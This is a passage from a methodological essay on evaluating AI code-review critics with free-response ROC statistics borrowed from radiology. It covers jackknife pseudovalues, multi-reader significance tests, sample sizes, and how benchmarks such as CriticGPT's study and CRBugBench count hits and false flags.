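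The model also assumes that false suspicions are equally frequent on clean and flawed outputs, but there is evidence against this. In *What Counts as a Mistake?*, two-thirds of the recitation units were clean, yet nearly all the false flags fell on the flawed ones. Some of these flags may have narrowly missed real mistakes. The lung software that Sun and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. Radiologists seem to show the opposite pattern. *The FROC should not be used to measure performance* describes them as more reluctant to mark healthy tissue on diseased cases, as if they sensed disease and became more cautious.

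Programs with two bugs can show whether hits are independent. If a critic finds each bug 60% of the time and the hits are independent, then out of 100 programs it should find both bugs in 36, just one of them in 48 and neither in 16. More programs than expected with both or neither found would suggest that some programs are harder than others. More than expected with just one found would suggest that finding one bug makes the critic less likely to find the other.

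The model's weakest assumption seems to be that the threshold is fixed. In the model's terms, the longer accounts of checking in the restaurant study by Chen and colleagues mainly lowered the threshold, ζ, so it varied with the text around the error. A study whose outputs differ in tone or length may therefore be averaging over many thresholds. People's standards also drift. In *Serial dependence in a simulated clinical visual search task*, observers' errors were biased towards the previous image, an effect that lasted about 12 seconds. Starting a new session for every output should prevent similar carryover in a language model.

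The model assumes that suspicion begins with a location. This mostly holds for people. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, observers saw mammograms for a quarter of a second or a full second and rarely detected a mass that they couldn't locate. Only low-density images gave any hint that they did so more often than guessing would produce. A language model might more easily than a person detect that a final answer is wrong before it can identify the faulty step. The wrong steps that Zhang and colleagues' step-checker named are consistent with that explanation, but also with ordinary false suspicions.

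Finally, the model assumes perfect matching of flags to errors. A loose matching rule would count some false suspicions as hits and make ν′ look too high.

### When one discovery ends the search

Radiologists who find one abnormality are sometimes less likely to find the next, an effect called *satisfaction of search*. Chakraborty says that the search model doesn't account for this effect, because the model treats the chance of noticing each lesion as independent of the others.

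The effect also occurs outside X-ray reading. *Pitfalls and triumphs of visual search for cancerous moles* (Markley, Conn and Moore, 2026) lists quitting early after finding one of several targets as a known cause of missed targets. People also quit before finding anything. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes the decision to stop as a trade-off between saving time and risking a miss, and cites experiments by Dukewich and Klein in which larger displays probably made people give up too soon.

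It is much less clear whether language models do this. Claude Haiku 4.5 listed fewer errors when a prompt gave it a low count, but it stopped because of that count, not because it had found an error. The recitation results suggest the opposite, since units with real mistakes received extra flags. *FLAWS* can't test this because it kept only one error per paper.

A direct test needs three versions of each program: one with a bug on line 12, one with a bug on line 31, and one with both. Suppose a critic finds the line 31 bug in 70% of programs when it is the only bug, but in 50% when the line 12 bug is also present. The code around line 31 is identical in both versions, so the line 12 bug must have caused the drop, provided that it doesn't hide the effects of the line 31 bug. Comparing detection rates for the same bug also controls for differences in difficulty between bugs, which could hide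 the effect in a simple count of programs where the critic found one bug.

The working notes could then show whether the critic stopped looking or noticed line 31 and left it out. If it stopped looking, the easiest remedy may be to fix the first bug and run the same critic again.

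## Testing whether two critics differ

The critic that read the eight programs has a wAFROC area of 0.568. Suppose a second critic raises the same flags but also finds the bug in program B and rates it 4. Its area is 0.755, about 0.19 higher. But the whole difference comes from one bug in one program, and another eight programs might not contain a bug like it. A significance test compares the difference with how much it would vary from one set of programs to the next.

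### Why flags aren't independent observations

A test that treats every planted bug as independent will probably report too many differences that are due to chance, because bugs in the same program share its length, style and difficulty. Suppose a critic reads 40 programs with three bugs each and finds 60% of the 120 bugs. If the bugs were independent, the standard error of that hit rate would be √(0.6 × 0.4/120), or 4.5 percentage points. If the critic always found either all three bugs in a program or none of them, the study would have only 40 independent observations, and the standard error would be 7.7 points. Real critics probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

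False flags cluster too. A critic that misreads one helper function may complain about every line that calls it.

One critic's flags are also correlated across programs. A critic with a low reporting threshold flags many locations in every program, and one that overlooks off-by-one errors overlooks them wherever they occur. A thousand flags from one critic are therefore weak evidence about other critics.

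The remedy for clustering within programs is to resample whole programs, keeping or dropping all the flags on a program together. Statisticians had worried that free-response analysis neglected correlations within an image. *Analyzing FROC data*, another chapter of Chakraborty's textbook, responds by quoting other researchers, who wrote that the jackknife approach "respects the correlation structure in the images". If a test set contains several versions of one program, the researcher should leave them all out together.

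### Leaving out one program at a time

JAFROC starts with the area for all *N* outputs, θ. The researcher removes output *k*, recomputes the area as θ₍ₖ₎, and forms a *pseudovalue*:

*Y*ₖ = *N*θ − (*N* − 1)θ₍ₖ₎

Removing program B raises the first critic's area from 0.568 to 0.674, so B's pseudovalue is 8 × 0.568 − 7 × 0.674 = −0.174. The other programs work the same way:

| Program left out | Area without it | Pseudovalue |
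|---|---|---|
| A | 0.521 | 0.896 |
| B | 0.674 | −0.174 |
| C | 0.590 | 0.410 |
| D | 0.486 | 1.139 |
| E | 0.500 | 1.042 |
| F | 0.597 | 0.361 |
| G | 0.674 | −0.174 |
| H | 0.500 | 1.042 |

A pseudovalue measures one program's contribution to the area, and it can be negative or greater than 1. Program B lowers the area because the critic missed its only bug, and program G lowers it because the critic gave a false flag in it a rating of 3. The eight pseudovalues average 0.568, the original area. Their standard deviation is 0.541, so the standard error of the area is 0.541/√8 = 0.19.

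To compare the two critics, the researcher subtracts the first critic's pseudovalue from the second's for each program. The difference is 1.5 for program B and between −0.25 and 0.33 for the others. These differences average 0.19, which is the second critic's lead, with a standard error of 0.21. A paired *t*-test gives *P* ≈ 0.39, so these programs provide almost no evidence that the second critic is better in general.

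The procedure works for any figure of merit that reduces a critic's results to one number. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* (2026), a dental study, left out each of 56 cases in turn to test differences in ROC area, sensitivity and specificity.

### Several critics, two conditions

Many studies test whether some form of help improves reviewers in general. In a *fully crossed* design, every critic reviews every output both with and without the help. For example, six programmers who each review 100 programs with and without an AI assistant produce 1,200 reviews. Comparing the same programmers on the same programs removes much of the variation in skill and difficulty. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026) compared cardiologists' ROC areas with and without AI in this way.

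When the critics are people, the order of the reviews needs care. In *Comparison of two-view versus single-view digital breast tomosynthesis and 2D-mammography* (Hadjipanteli, Polyviou and colleagues, 2021), six radiologists read images from 118 patients in two sessions, two weeks apart. In the first session, they saw the full set of images for half the patients and a reduced set, which needed half the radiation, for the other half. The halves were swapped in the second session, so any benefit from having seen a patient before applied equally to both conditions.

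The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM) method, one of two standard methods for analyzing such data, computes a pseudovalue for every combination of condition, critic and output, then applies an analysis of variance to the pseudovalues. The condition is a *fixed* effect because the researcher cares about those two specific conditions. Critics and outputs are usually *random* effects, meaning that they are treated as samples from larger populations. The test then allows for the chance that other critics or outputs would have given a different result.

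The Obuchowski-Rockette (OR) method works with the areas themselves. For condition *i* and critic *j*, its model is

θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + *R*ⱼ + (τ*R*)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall level, τᵢ the effect of the condition, *R*ⱼ the critic's general ability, and (τ*R*)ᵢⱼ the critic's individual response to the condition. The errors εᵢⱼ are correlated because all the critics read the same outputs. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) states that the two methods are equivalent for a fully crossed design if both estimate the areas the same way and the OR method uses the jackknife for its error terms.

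With *r* critics and two conditions, the test statistic is

*F* = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + *r* × max(Cov₂ − Cov₃, 0)]

MS(T) is *r*/2 times the squared difference between the two average areas. MS(TR) is half the variance of the critics' individual differences. Cov₂ is the covariance between two critics' errors in the same condition, and Cov₃ is the covariance between two critics' errors in different conditions. The covariance term accounts for variation due to the choice of outputs.

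Three of the six radiologists had larger areas with the full set of images, and three with the reduced set. The individual differences ran from −0.043 to 0.051 and averaged 0.006 in favour of the reduced set. These differences give an MS(T) of about 0.00011 and an MS(TR) of about 0.00066. Without the covariance term, *F* is 0.17 and *P* is 0.69. Hadjipanteli and colleagues treated both radiologists and patients as random and reported *P* = 0.716.

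That result doesn't show that the two sets of images are equally good. A team that wants to replace an expensive critic with a cheap one needs a *noninferiority* test. The team states beforehand the largest loss of area it would accept, and the test has to rule out any larger loss.

Fully crossed studies require many reviews from each human reviewer. With 12 programmers and 120 programs, each programmer would do 240 reviews. A *split-plot* design could divide them into three groups, each with four programmers and 40 programs, and use a fully crossed design within each group. Each programmer would then do 80 reviews. Obuchowski found in *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs* that such designs can be statistically efficient. They usually need more programs in total, but adding programs is easy when the researcher can plant errors in as many as necessary.

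Using different readers for each method takes more readers and more readings than having the same readers use both. In one example from Hillis and Schartz, a study in which eight readers each use both methods needs 2,144 readings in total. With separate groups, it needs 20 readers and 2,700 readings for the same power.

### Studies with two factors

A study may vary two things at once, such as the assistant's model and the length of its explanations. Thompson, Chakraborty and colleagues (2016) did this in a planted-error study, *Effect of reconstruction methods and x-ray tube current–time product on nodule detection*. They put artificial nodules in a model of a human chest, scanned it at four exposure settings and reconstructed the images in two ways. Eleven observers searched 34 images with nodules and 34 without under all eight combinations.

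Thompson and colleagues compared four exposures and two construction methods. Comparing every pair of the eight combinations would have required 28 tests, 12 of them between combinations that differed in both factors. Instead, they averaged the areas over the two construction methods to test exposure, then over the four exposures to test the construction method. They lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025 because they were running two tests. They found a significant difference between exposures (*P* < 0.001) but not between construction methods (*P* = 0.789).

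They treated the images as fixed because all of them came from one artificial chest, so the conclusions apply only to that chest. Similarly, a critique study that plants every bug in one company's codebase can support conclusions about that codebase, but those conclusions may not hold for others.

### Repeated runs of one model

A researcher with access to only one model cannot treat ten runs of it as ten critics. In Hillis and Schartz's account, the error term comes partly from the choice of cases and partly from *within-reader* variation, the difference between one reader's interpretations of the same images on separate occasions. Ten runs of a model are ten readings by the same reader, so they measure only within-reader variation.

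Suppose a new prompt raises one model's area by 0.10 and another's by 0.02, but lowers a third's by 0.03. The average gain is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.038 across the three models, so the evidence of a general benefit is weak. If the researcher runs only the first model ten times and the gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error is 0.006, which is strong evidence that the prompt helps that model but not that it helps others.

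Repeated runs are still useful because they let the researcher separate within-reader variation from variation due to the cases. Radiologists seldom have time to read everything twice. The researcher should average each model's area over its runs, then enter one area per model and condition. Averaging reduces sampling noise but not the differences between models or between programs.

Hillis and Schartz recommend using at least four readers to draw conclusions about readers in general, and a fixed-reader analysis if there are fewer. Even four AI critics may be too few if they are closely related. Four models from one company share much of their training, so they do not represent AI critics as a whole well.

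Most model comparisons are about particular models, and these should treat the outputs as random and the models as fixed, as in the paired test on the eight programs. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–based Automatic Detection Algorithm*, a study of software that looks for tuberculosis, similarly treated both readers and cases as random when it analyzed physicians as a group, but only cases as random when it analyzed individual readers.

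### How many outputs and critics

Hillis and Schartz calculate power from a quantity called the noncentrality parameter. The larger it is, the more likely the study is to detect a real difference *d* between the average areas:

λ = (*r**d*²/2) / [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov₁ + (*r* − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

σ²_TR measures how much critics vary in their response to the condition, σ²_ε is the error variance of a single area, and Cov₁ is the covariance between one critic's errors in the two conditions. The difference enters as a square because *F* compares variances, and its numerator contains the squared difference between the averages. The error variance and covariances shrink in proportion as the number of outputs grows. If critics all respond alike, detecting half the difference therefore takes four times as many outputs.

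Halving the difference to be detected more than quadruples the number of cases needed when that difference varies among readers. In one of Hillis and Schartz's examples, six readers need 172 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06. Entering 0.03 in the same formulas gives more than 1,000 cases, rather than four times 172, or 688, because extra cases do not reduce the test-by-reader interaction variance, σ²_TR.

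Adding critics can help much more. Another example uses data from a study of tears in the aorta and aims to detect a difference of 0.05 with the same power:

| Readers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

With five readers treated as fixed, 126 cases would be enough, but the conclusion would cover only those five.

The variances are best estimated from a pilot study. The target difference should be the smallest one that would matter in practice. A researcher who instead uses the difference observed in the pilot will have too little power if the true difference is smaller.

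### Whether location adds power

Chakraborty's main argument for the greater power of the wAFROC area is that it gives a larger difference between readers, and the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. In the simulation with two equally lax readers, the difference was 0.061 in wAFROC area and 0.037 in ROC area. If everything else were equal, an ROC study would therefore need (0.061/0.037)², or about 2.7, times as many cases.

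Thompson and colleagues point out that ROC areas run from 0.5 to 1 and AFROC-type areas from 0 to 1, so larger differences are expected with AFROC-type areas. These larger differences may not increase power, because a wider scale also increases the standard error. Power increases only if the difference grows proportionally more than its standard error.

Chakraborty (2002), in *Comparison of free-response and ROC analyses in modality comparison studies*, tested this more directly. Each simulated trial had five readers and 200 cases, half of which contained one target. The two conditions were equally good in 100 trials and differed in another 100. The results of the two groups of trials were 1.6 times as far apart with AFROC as with ROC, whether or not the simulation included correlations within images.

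Real data can show what the two analyses look like side by side. *Analyzing FROC data* uses readings by four radiologists under five imaging conditions, which Federica Zanca collected. For the best and worst conditions, the results were:

| | wAFROC | Inferred ROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in area | 0.055 | 0.042 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.030 to 0.080 | 0.007 to 0.077 |
| *P* for the test of all five conditions | 0.00012 | 0.032 |

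The wAFROC difference is larger and its interval is narrower, so the change of scale can't explain the result. But the same six of the ten pairs of conditions were significantly different under both methods, and according to the chapter, a smaller *P* value in one dataset doesn't prove greater power. The simulations are better evidence of greater power, although they depend on their model of how readers behave.

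A separate experiment raises doubts about inferring ROC area from free-response marks. In *Correlation of free-response and receiver-operating-characteristic area-under-the-curve estimates* (2012), Zanca, Hillis and colleagues had four radiologists mark and rate lesions on 200 mammograms, half of them abnormal. Eighteen months later, the same radiologists gave each mammogram a single rating. The free-response area correlated at 0.76 with the ROC area inferred from the same marks, but at only 0.32 with the ROC area from the later ratings. The two ROC areas correlated at 0.40.

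Zanca and colleagues concluded that using the highest rating as the verdict might be questionable. The long gap may also have lowered the correlations, since people don't repeat their own judgments exactly. The experiment measured agreement between the areas, so it doesn't show which method has more power. Still, if a critique study needs a verdict on each whole program, asking for one is safer than inferring it from the flags.

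### Bootstraps and fitted curves

The bootstrap is a simple alternative to the jackknife. The researcher draws programs at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original set. Drawing flawed and clean programs separately keeps the number of each constant. One sample from the eight programs might contain A, B, B, D, E, F, G and G, which gives the first critic an area of 0.391. After several thousand samples, the middle 95% of the areas form a confidence interval.

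To compare two critics, the researcher scores both on the same resampled programs and records the difference in their scores. Resampling only the programs treats the critics as fixed, so if the conclusion is meant to cover other critics, the researcher has to resample the critics too.

Sun and colleagues object that nobody has proved the mathematical results needed to justify bootstrap intervals for these areas. Their smooth-curve method, from December 2025, derives confidence intervals from the fitted curve. It also gives an interval for the fraction of errors hit at a fixed false-positive rate, which they say no earlier free-response method could do. A team that has promised to flag at most 5% of clean programs needs this interval.

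The method assumes that flags are independent, which is doubtful for language models, but it still performed well in simulations with mild dependence.

Their model extends an older one, initial detection and candidate analysis. *Investigation of methods for analyzing location specific observer performance data* compared the older model with JAFROC. It recommended the older model for detection software whose developers can see every candidate the program considered, and JAFROC for human readers. The largest gap in power, 35% for JAFROC and 27% for the older model, arose when readers reported cautiously and the data were highly correlated. One reason is that JAFROC gives weight to unmarked normal images and unmarked lesions. Like human readers, most AI critics return only the flags they choose to report, so JAFROC is the better default for them.

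### Software and a study to imitate

RJafroc, Chakraborty's free package for the statistical language R, does these calculations. According to CRAN's *RJafroc* page, version 2.1.2 (November 2022) runs both the DBM and OR tests on fully crossed studies and estimates sample sizes. It can also compare one AI system with a group of people who read the same cases. R-universe's *RJafroc* page, for version 2.1.3, lists separate functions for pseudovalues and for some split-plot designs. The package replaces an older Windows program, though *Endoleak detection with photon-counting detector CT at various radiation doses* (2026) still used the old one.

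*Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* (Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) is a good example of a complete study. Doctors looked for lung abnormalities on chest X-rays, first alone and then with software that marked suspicious areas.

| What to report | What Toda and colleagues reported |
|---|---|
| Cases | 60 abnormal and 140 normal X-rays |
| Readers | 12 doctors, three from each of four groups |
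| True locations | Areas on which at least two of three radiologists agreed |
| Ratings | A confidence from 0 to 1 for each mark |
| Figure of merit | wAFROC area, with equal weights within each case |
| Test | DBM, with readers and cases random, at a 0.05 threshold |
| Software | RJafroc 2.0.1 |
| Result | Average area rose from 0.746 to 0.810 |

The text gives *P* = 0.007 for the main result, but a table gives 0.023. The methods section omits how close a mark had to be to a lesion to count as a hit. *Analyzing FROC data* advises stating that distance and repeating the analysis with a different one, perhaps twice as large, to see whether the conclusion changes.

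Toda and colleagues also give a confidence interval for each average area but none for the difference. The two intervals, 0.668 to 0.823 and 0.746 to 0.873, overlap considerably even though the difference is significant. Because the same doctors read the same X-rays both times, the two areas share much of their uncertainty, and the shared part cancels when one is subtracted from the other. An interval for the difference would have shown this reduced uncertainty directly.

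The order of the readings is a more serious problem. Every doctor first read each X-ray without help, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. A critique study could measure this effect by asking some reviewers to look again without help.

Results for the separate groups show how little three readers can establish. Junior residents gained the most, 0.136, but their gain was not significant (*P* = 0.078). Physicians who weren't lung specialists gained about half as much, 0.069, and their gain was significant (*P* = 0.029). It would be wrong to conclude that the software helps those physicians but not the residents.

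## What would change in AI critique research

In Toda and colleagues' study, doctors gave a confidence rating for every mark they made, on both normal and abnormal X-rays. Studies of AI critics seldom collect confidence ratings for comments on both flawed and error-free work. They usually report the share of known errors a critic caught and a separate measure of bad comments. A reader often can't tell whether the critic with the higher catch rate is better at spotting errors or just comments more.

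### CriticGPT's trade-off curve

In OpenAI's influential planted-error study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They also tried to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT quoted passages from the code and commented on each, so each flag had a location.

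Contractors compared four critiques at a time without knowing who or what had written them. They scored from 1 to 7 whether each critique had caught the planted bug, and used separate scales to record whether it had at least one nitpick and at least one invented bug. The bug-catching scores can't serve as free-response ROC ratings because they measure the grader's confidence in a match, not the critic's confidence in its flag.

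To vary the length of critiques, the researchers generated 28 candidates for each program. They scored each candidate with a model that predicts contractors' preferences, added a bonus for each quoted passage, and kept the candidate with the highest total. Raising the bonus increased the average number of comments from two to five. The researchers then plotted the share of comprehensive critiques, meaning those that missed no clear and severe problem, against the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs. Longer critiques were comprehensive more often, but they also had more nitpicks and invented bugs.

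The plot resembles an FROC curve because a single setting controls how readily the critic comments. When it comments more readily, it finds more problems but also makes more mistakes. The bonus has an effect similar to the instructions to be stricter or more lenient in Egan's hearing experiment. Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off between problems found and mistakes than the model alone.

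The plot uses bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's code, and its vertical axis is based on graders' judgments of whether a critique missed anything serious, not on the fraction of planted errors hit. Graders agreed with one another less on that question than on whether a critique included one particular bug.

The horizontal measure doesn't count false flags either. Suppose each comment has an independent 20% chance of being false:

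| Comments | Critiques with at least one false comment | False comments per critique |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 89% | 2.0 |

Going from five comments to ten doubles the number of false comments but raises the share of critiques with at least one false comment by only 22 percentage points. The AFROC curve has a similar limit, but it plots that share for clean outputs, and this test included no clean outputs.

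The points on CriticGPT's curve also come from different critiques, so a two-comment critique may share no comments with the five-comment critique of the same program. If CriticGPT had rated each comment, a researcher could have drawn the whole curve from one set of long critiques, computed the area under it, and tested differences between critics.

### Planted bugs and natural bugs

Several recent benchmarks use bugs that programmers made by accident. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, started with faults that had cost a short-video company money and traced each one to the code change that introduced it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, did the same on a larger scale with CRBugBench, which has 1,000 changes from public projects and 800 from one company's private code.

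Natural bugs are realistic, but researchers know only about the ones somebody found, which tends to make the sample too easy. McAleese and colleagues report that their natural bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to catch. In CRBugBench, reviewers caught half of the public bugs before the change was merged, and users or developers reported the other half afterwards. Claude Opus 5, the best of ten models, caught 79.6% of the bugs reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting its first five comments, and bugs that nobody has found yet may be harder still.

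Performance also depends on the kind of code. It fell by up to 25.5% on the company's private code, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects.

Training a critic on planted bugs can skew which errors it reports. After training, CriticGPT tended to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Planted bugs can also miss the ways real code misleads readers. In one CRBugBench task, a code comment and the change description both stated the intended behaviour, and every model accepted the code even though it failed to implement that behaviour. The mismatch between comment and code seems to have hidden this natural bug, although such mismatches can make planted bugs easier to find.

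The main drawback of using natural bugs is that clean outputs are hard to find. *SWR-Bench* sorts 1,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) into those that needed correction and those that didn't. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify each one three times from its review history and kept only those on which all three results agreed. They then used an algorithm to look for problems that the human reviewers had missed.

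Such checks are worth doing because one person's approval is weak evidence that an output has no errors. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave only 6% of "flawless" answers a rating that low.

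Researchers who build benchmarks from natural bugs could get closer to clean outputs by applying the known fix to each buggy change. The two versions would then differ only in that bug, and a critic that made the same complaint about both wouldn't deserve credit for a hit. The fixed version could still contain other bugs, so someone would have to check the critic's flags on it.

### Four kinds of "false positive"

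Even studies that measure mistakes can give the rates misleading names. Lu and colleagues' "false alarm rate" is the share of a critic's comments that fail to identify the key bug, averaged over changes. This is one minus precision, the share of flags that are hits. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses "FPR" for the share of comments that a model judge considers fabricated. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* treats correct code as the positive class, so a false positive is a buggy program that the model accepts. All three differ from the false-positive rate on an AFROC curve, which is the share of clean outputs with at least one false flag.

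A critic can have a low false alarm rate, as Lu and colleagues define it, simply because it seldom comments. One version of their system, using Llama 3.1 70B, found none of the key bugs but had a rate of 46.67%, while most versions had rates of 80% to 95%. The published percentages imply that the test had 45 code changes, and a change without comments appears to count as zero. The system therefore seems to have made only wrong comments on 21 changes and no comments on the other 24. An AFROC analysis would give it no credit for those 24, because it credits silence only on clean changes and this test had none.

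### What the studies record

Two related benchmarks come closer to counting false flags. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) took known bugs from open-source Python projects, found the pull requests that had introduced them, and had a model judge classify each comment as a bug hit, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated this in November with more systems and three judges.

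| Study | Errors | Clean outputs | Locations | Rating for each flag | False flags | What rescoring could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Planted and natural | None in the main tests | Quoted passages | None | Whether a critique has any | Nothing, because the dataset is private |
| Lu and colleagues | Natural | None | Lines | Scores from 1 to 7, used as filters | Share of comments that miss the key bug | Nothing from the released code alone |
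| *SWR-Bench* | Natural | Yes | Some issues have no single line | None in its F1 score | Only through precision | One point at most, without ratings |
| Yang and colleagues | Natural | None | Described in each finding | Rank by severity | Not judged | A curve, after new reviews of the public tasks |
| *CR-Bench* | Natural | None | File and line | None in its scores | Comments judged to be noise | One FROC point per system |
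| *CR-Bench-v2* | Natural | None | File and line | Severity, three levels | Noise, according to three judges | One FROC point per judge, given the number of comments |
| Kumar | Natural | None | Lines | Severity, three levels | Comments judged to be fabricated | An FROC curve from the released outputs |
| *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* | Planted | Yes | None | None | None, only verdicts | An ROC point now, or an AFROC curve with new flags |

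Kumar's released outputs look like the easiest place to start, although the prompt asked for four to six issues per pull request, so they don't show how many each model would have reported without that instruction. The programs from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* would suit an AFROC study because they come in correct and buggy pairs, and comparing the two versions shows where each bug is. But Farrag found that bugs in such short programs are now too easy for the best models.

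Four of these studies have severity scores or ranks that could stand in for confidence ratings, although severity is not the same as confidence. Lu and colleagues sorted comments by severity and kept the top ten, five or three. In one version of their system, the share of key bugs found fell from 32.6% to 25.9% to 17.8% as the list got shorter, while precision hardly changed (8.9%, 9.9% and 10.0%). Shortening the list therefore removed hits and false flags in nearly equal proportion, so severity did little to separate them.

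Ranking by severity worked better for Claude Opus 5 in CRBugBench. On the changes whose bugs reviewers had caught, the model averaged 5.8 comments, and 83% of its hits were among the first three. Random order would have put somewhat more than half of them there. The paper also reports that 89% of hits across all models were in the first three places, but this is weaker evidence of good ranking. Most models averaged fewer than four comments, and in a list of three or fewer, every hit is in the top three.

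### Catch rates with unequal numbers of flags

CRBugBench shows how much a ranking can depend on the number of comments. These are the results for bugs that reviewers had caught:

| Critic | Caught with 1 comment | With up to 3 | With up to 5 | With up to 10 | Average comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3% | 71.2% | 79.6% | 86.0% | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 65.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% | 2.7 |
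| Claude Opus 4.8, asked to be comprehensive | 47.4% | 69.5% | 75.5% | 78.4% | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 65.7% | 2.7 |

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 score almost the same when each makes one comment, but Opus 5 leads by 15 points when each can make up to five. The five-comment limit doesn't equalize how many comments they make, because Sonnet 5 usually stops well before reaching it. Opus 5 may detect more bugs, or it may report suspected bugs that Sonnet 5 also detects but leaves out.

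The reporting threshold seems to matter a good deal, judging by the two rows for Opus 4.8. The standard prompt encouraged models to report only important findings. When Yang and colleagues asked for a comprehensive list instead, the share of bugs Opus 4.8 caught with up to five comments rose by 5.5 points. Opus 5 gained only 0.3 points from the new prompt, so its lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from 9.6 points to 4.4.

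In this benchmark, as in *FLAWS*, extra comments can only help a critic because nobody judged the ones that didn't match a known bug. Adding clean changes to the test could reverse the ranking. Suppose Opus 5 flagged 95% of clean changes and Sonnet 5 flagged 70%. These rates are invented, but no published figure from CRBugBench rules them out. If each critic gave all its flags the same rating, the formula (1 + *h* − *f*)/2 would give AFROC areas of 0.455 for Opus 5 and 0.479 for Sonnet 5, both below the 0.5 for a critic that says nothing.

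Opus 5 may well be the better critic. Its first comment was slightly more successful, and good ratings would raise the area under its curve. A study designed to settle this would ask every model for even its weakest suspicions, collect a rating for each, and include clean changes.

### The right file and the wrong bug

Free-response scoring would also deny credit to comments in the wrong place. Across six leading models in CRBugBench, 95.6% of runs opened the file that contained the bug, 80.2% commented on that file, and 56.2% identified the bug. A benchmark that accepted any comment on the right file would overstate the catch rate by 24 percentage points. In the restaurant study, by contrast, nearly all hits were for the right reason.

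These figures also help separate failures of search from failures of recognition. The models nearly always opened the right file, so most failures happened after that. But opening a file doesn't show that a critic suspected the buggy line, so these runs can't be used to estimate the search model's ν′, the chance of noticing an error.

### How judges move the curve

A false-flag count is only as good as the labels behind it. In *CR-Bench-v2*, three model judges labelled the same comments by GPT-5.2, which had reviewed each change, criticized its own review and revised it. It made about 1,600 comments on 174 changes, or 9.2 per change, which is enough to work out where each judge would place it on an FROC plot:

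| Judge | Known bugs caught | Comments judged to be noise | False flags per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5% | 0.6% | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.2% | 10.5% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.2% | 19.6% | 1.80 |

The judges nearly agree on the point's height, but its horizontal position varies more than thirtyfold between them. Three expert developers also disagreed on these labels when they sorted 60 of the comments, with pairs agreeing 48% to 75% of the time.

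Results can differ even when the judge model is the same. In March, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Pereira and colleagues reported that self-revision reduced the share of GPT-5.2's comments that were useful (hits or valid suggestions) from 83.6% to 66.1%. In November, with the same judge model, they reported an increase from 81.7% to 89.5%. The experiments may have differed in their review or judging prompts, but the reversal is a good reason to publish the labelled comments along with the averages.

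### The case for precision and recall

McAleese and colleagues compare their trade-off to precision and recall, the share of known errors that a critic finds. Most programmers know these measures, which require neither clean outputs nor ratings. Precision is also practical because it measures how likely a critic's comment is to be worth reading. A team that will ship one critic with one prompt may not need a curve.

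On a single test set, the two approaches even contain much of the same information. If outputs have an average of *e* errors, and a critic has recall *h* and precision *p*, then

false flags per output = *e* × *h* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

A precision–recall curve can be redrawn as an FROC curve. For example, if each output contains one error, a critic with 60% recall and 50% precision raises 0.6 false flags per output on average.

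The conversion is only as good as the precision figure. In *CR-Bench*, precision counts every comment that misses the known bug as a failure, even a valid suggestion. Because each change has one known bug, dividing recall by precision gives the number of comments per change. Multiplying that by the share of comments judged to be noise gives the false flags:

| Critic | Bugs caught | F1 | Comments per change | Noise comments per change |
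|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27.0% | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with self-revision | 32.8% | 8.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18.4% | 5.9 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, with self-revision | 27.6% | 5.7 | 8.6 | 4.5 |

GPT-5.2 with one pass and GPT-5-mini with self-revision catch almost the same share of bugs and have similar F1 scores, but GPT-5-mini makes nearly four times as many noise comments. F1 barely reflects this difference because much of what it counts as failure is valid suggestions.

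F1 also fixes the relative weight of missed errors and false flags. Lu and colleagues use a similar index, the harmonic mean of the percentage of key bugs found and the precision. They tested a validator, a second model that filters comments before a programmer sees them. In the version with Llama 3.1 405B, the validator raised precision from 12.2% to 24.6% but cut the bugs found from 14 of 45 to 9. The index rose from 17.5 to 22.1. Each of these bugs had cost the company money, so the company might prefer to read more bad comments and catch the other five. A cost calculation would make that choice explicit.

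Precision also depends on how many errors the researcher planted. It doesn't distinguish a critic that raises ten false flags on one clean program from a critic that raises one false flag on each of ten clean programs, though the second would interrupt far more programmers.

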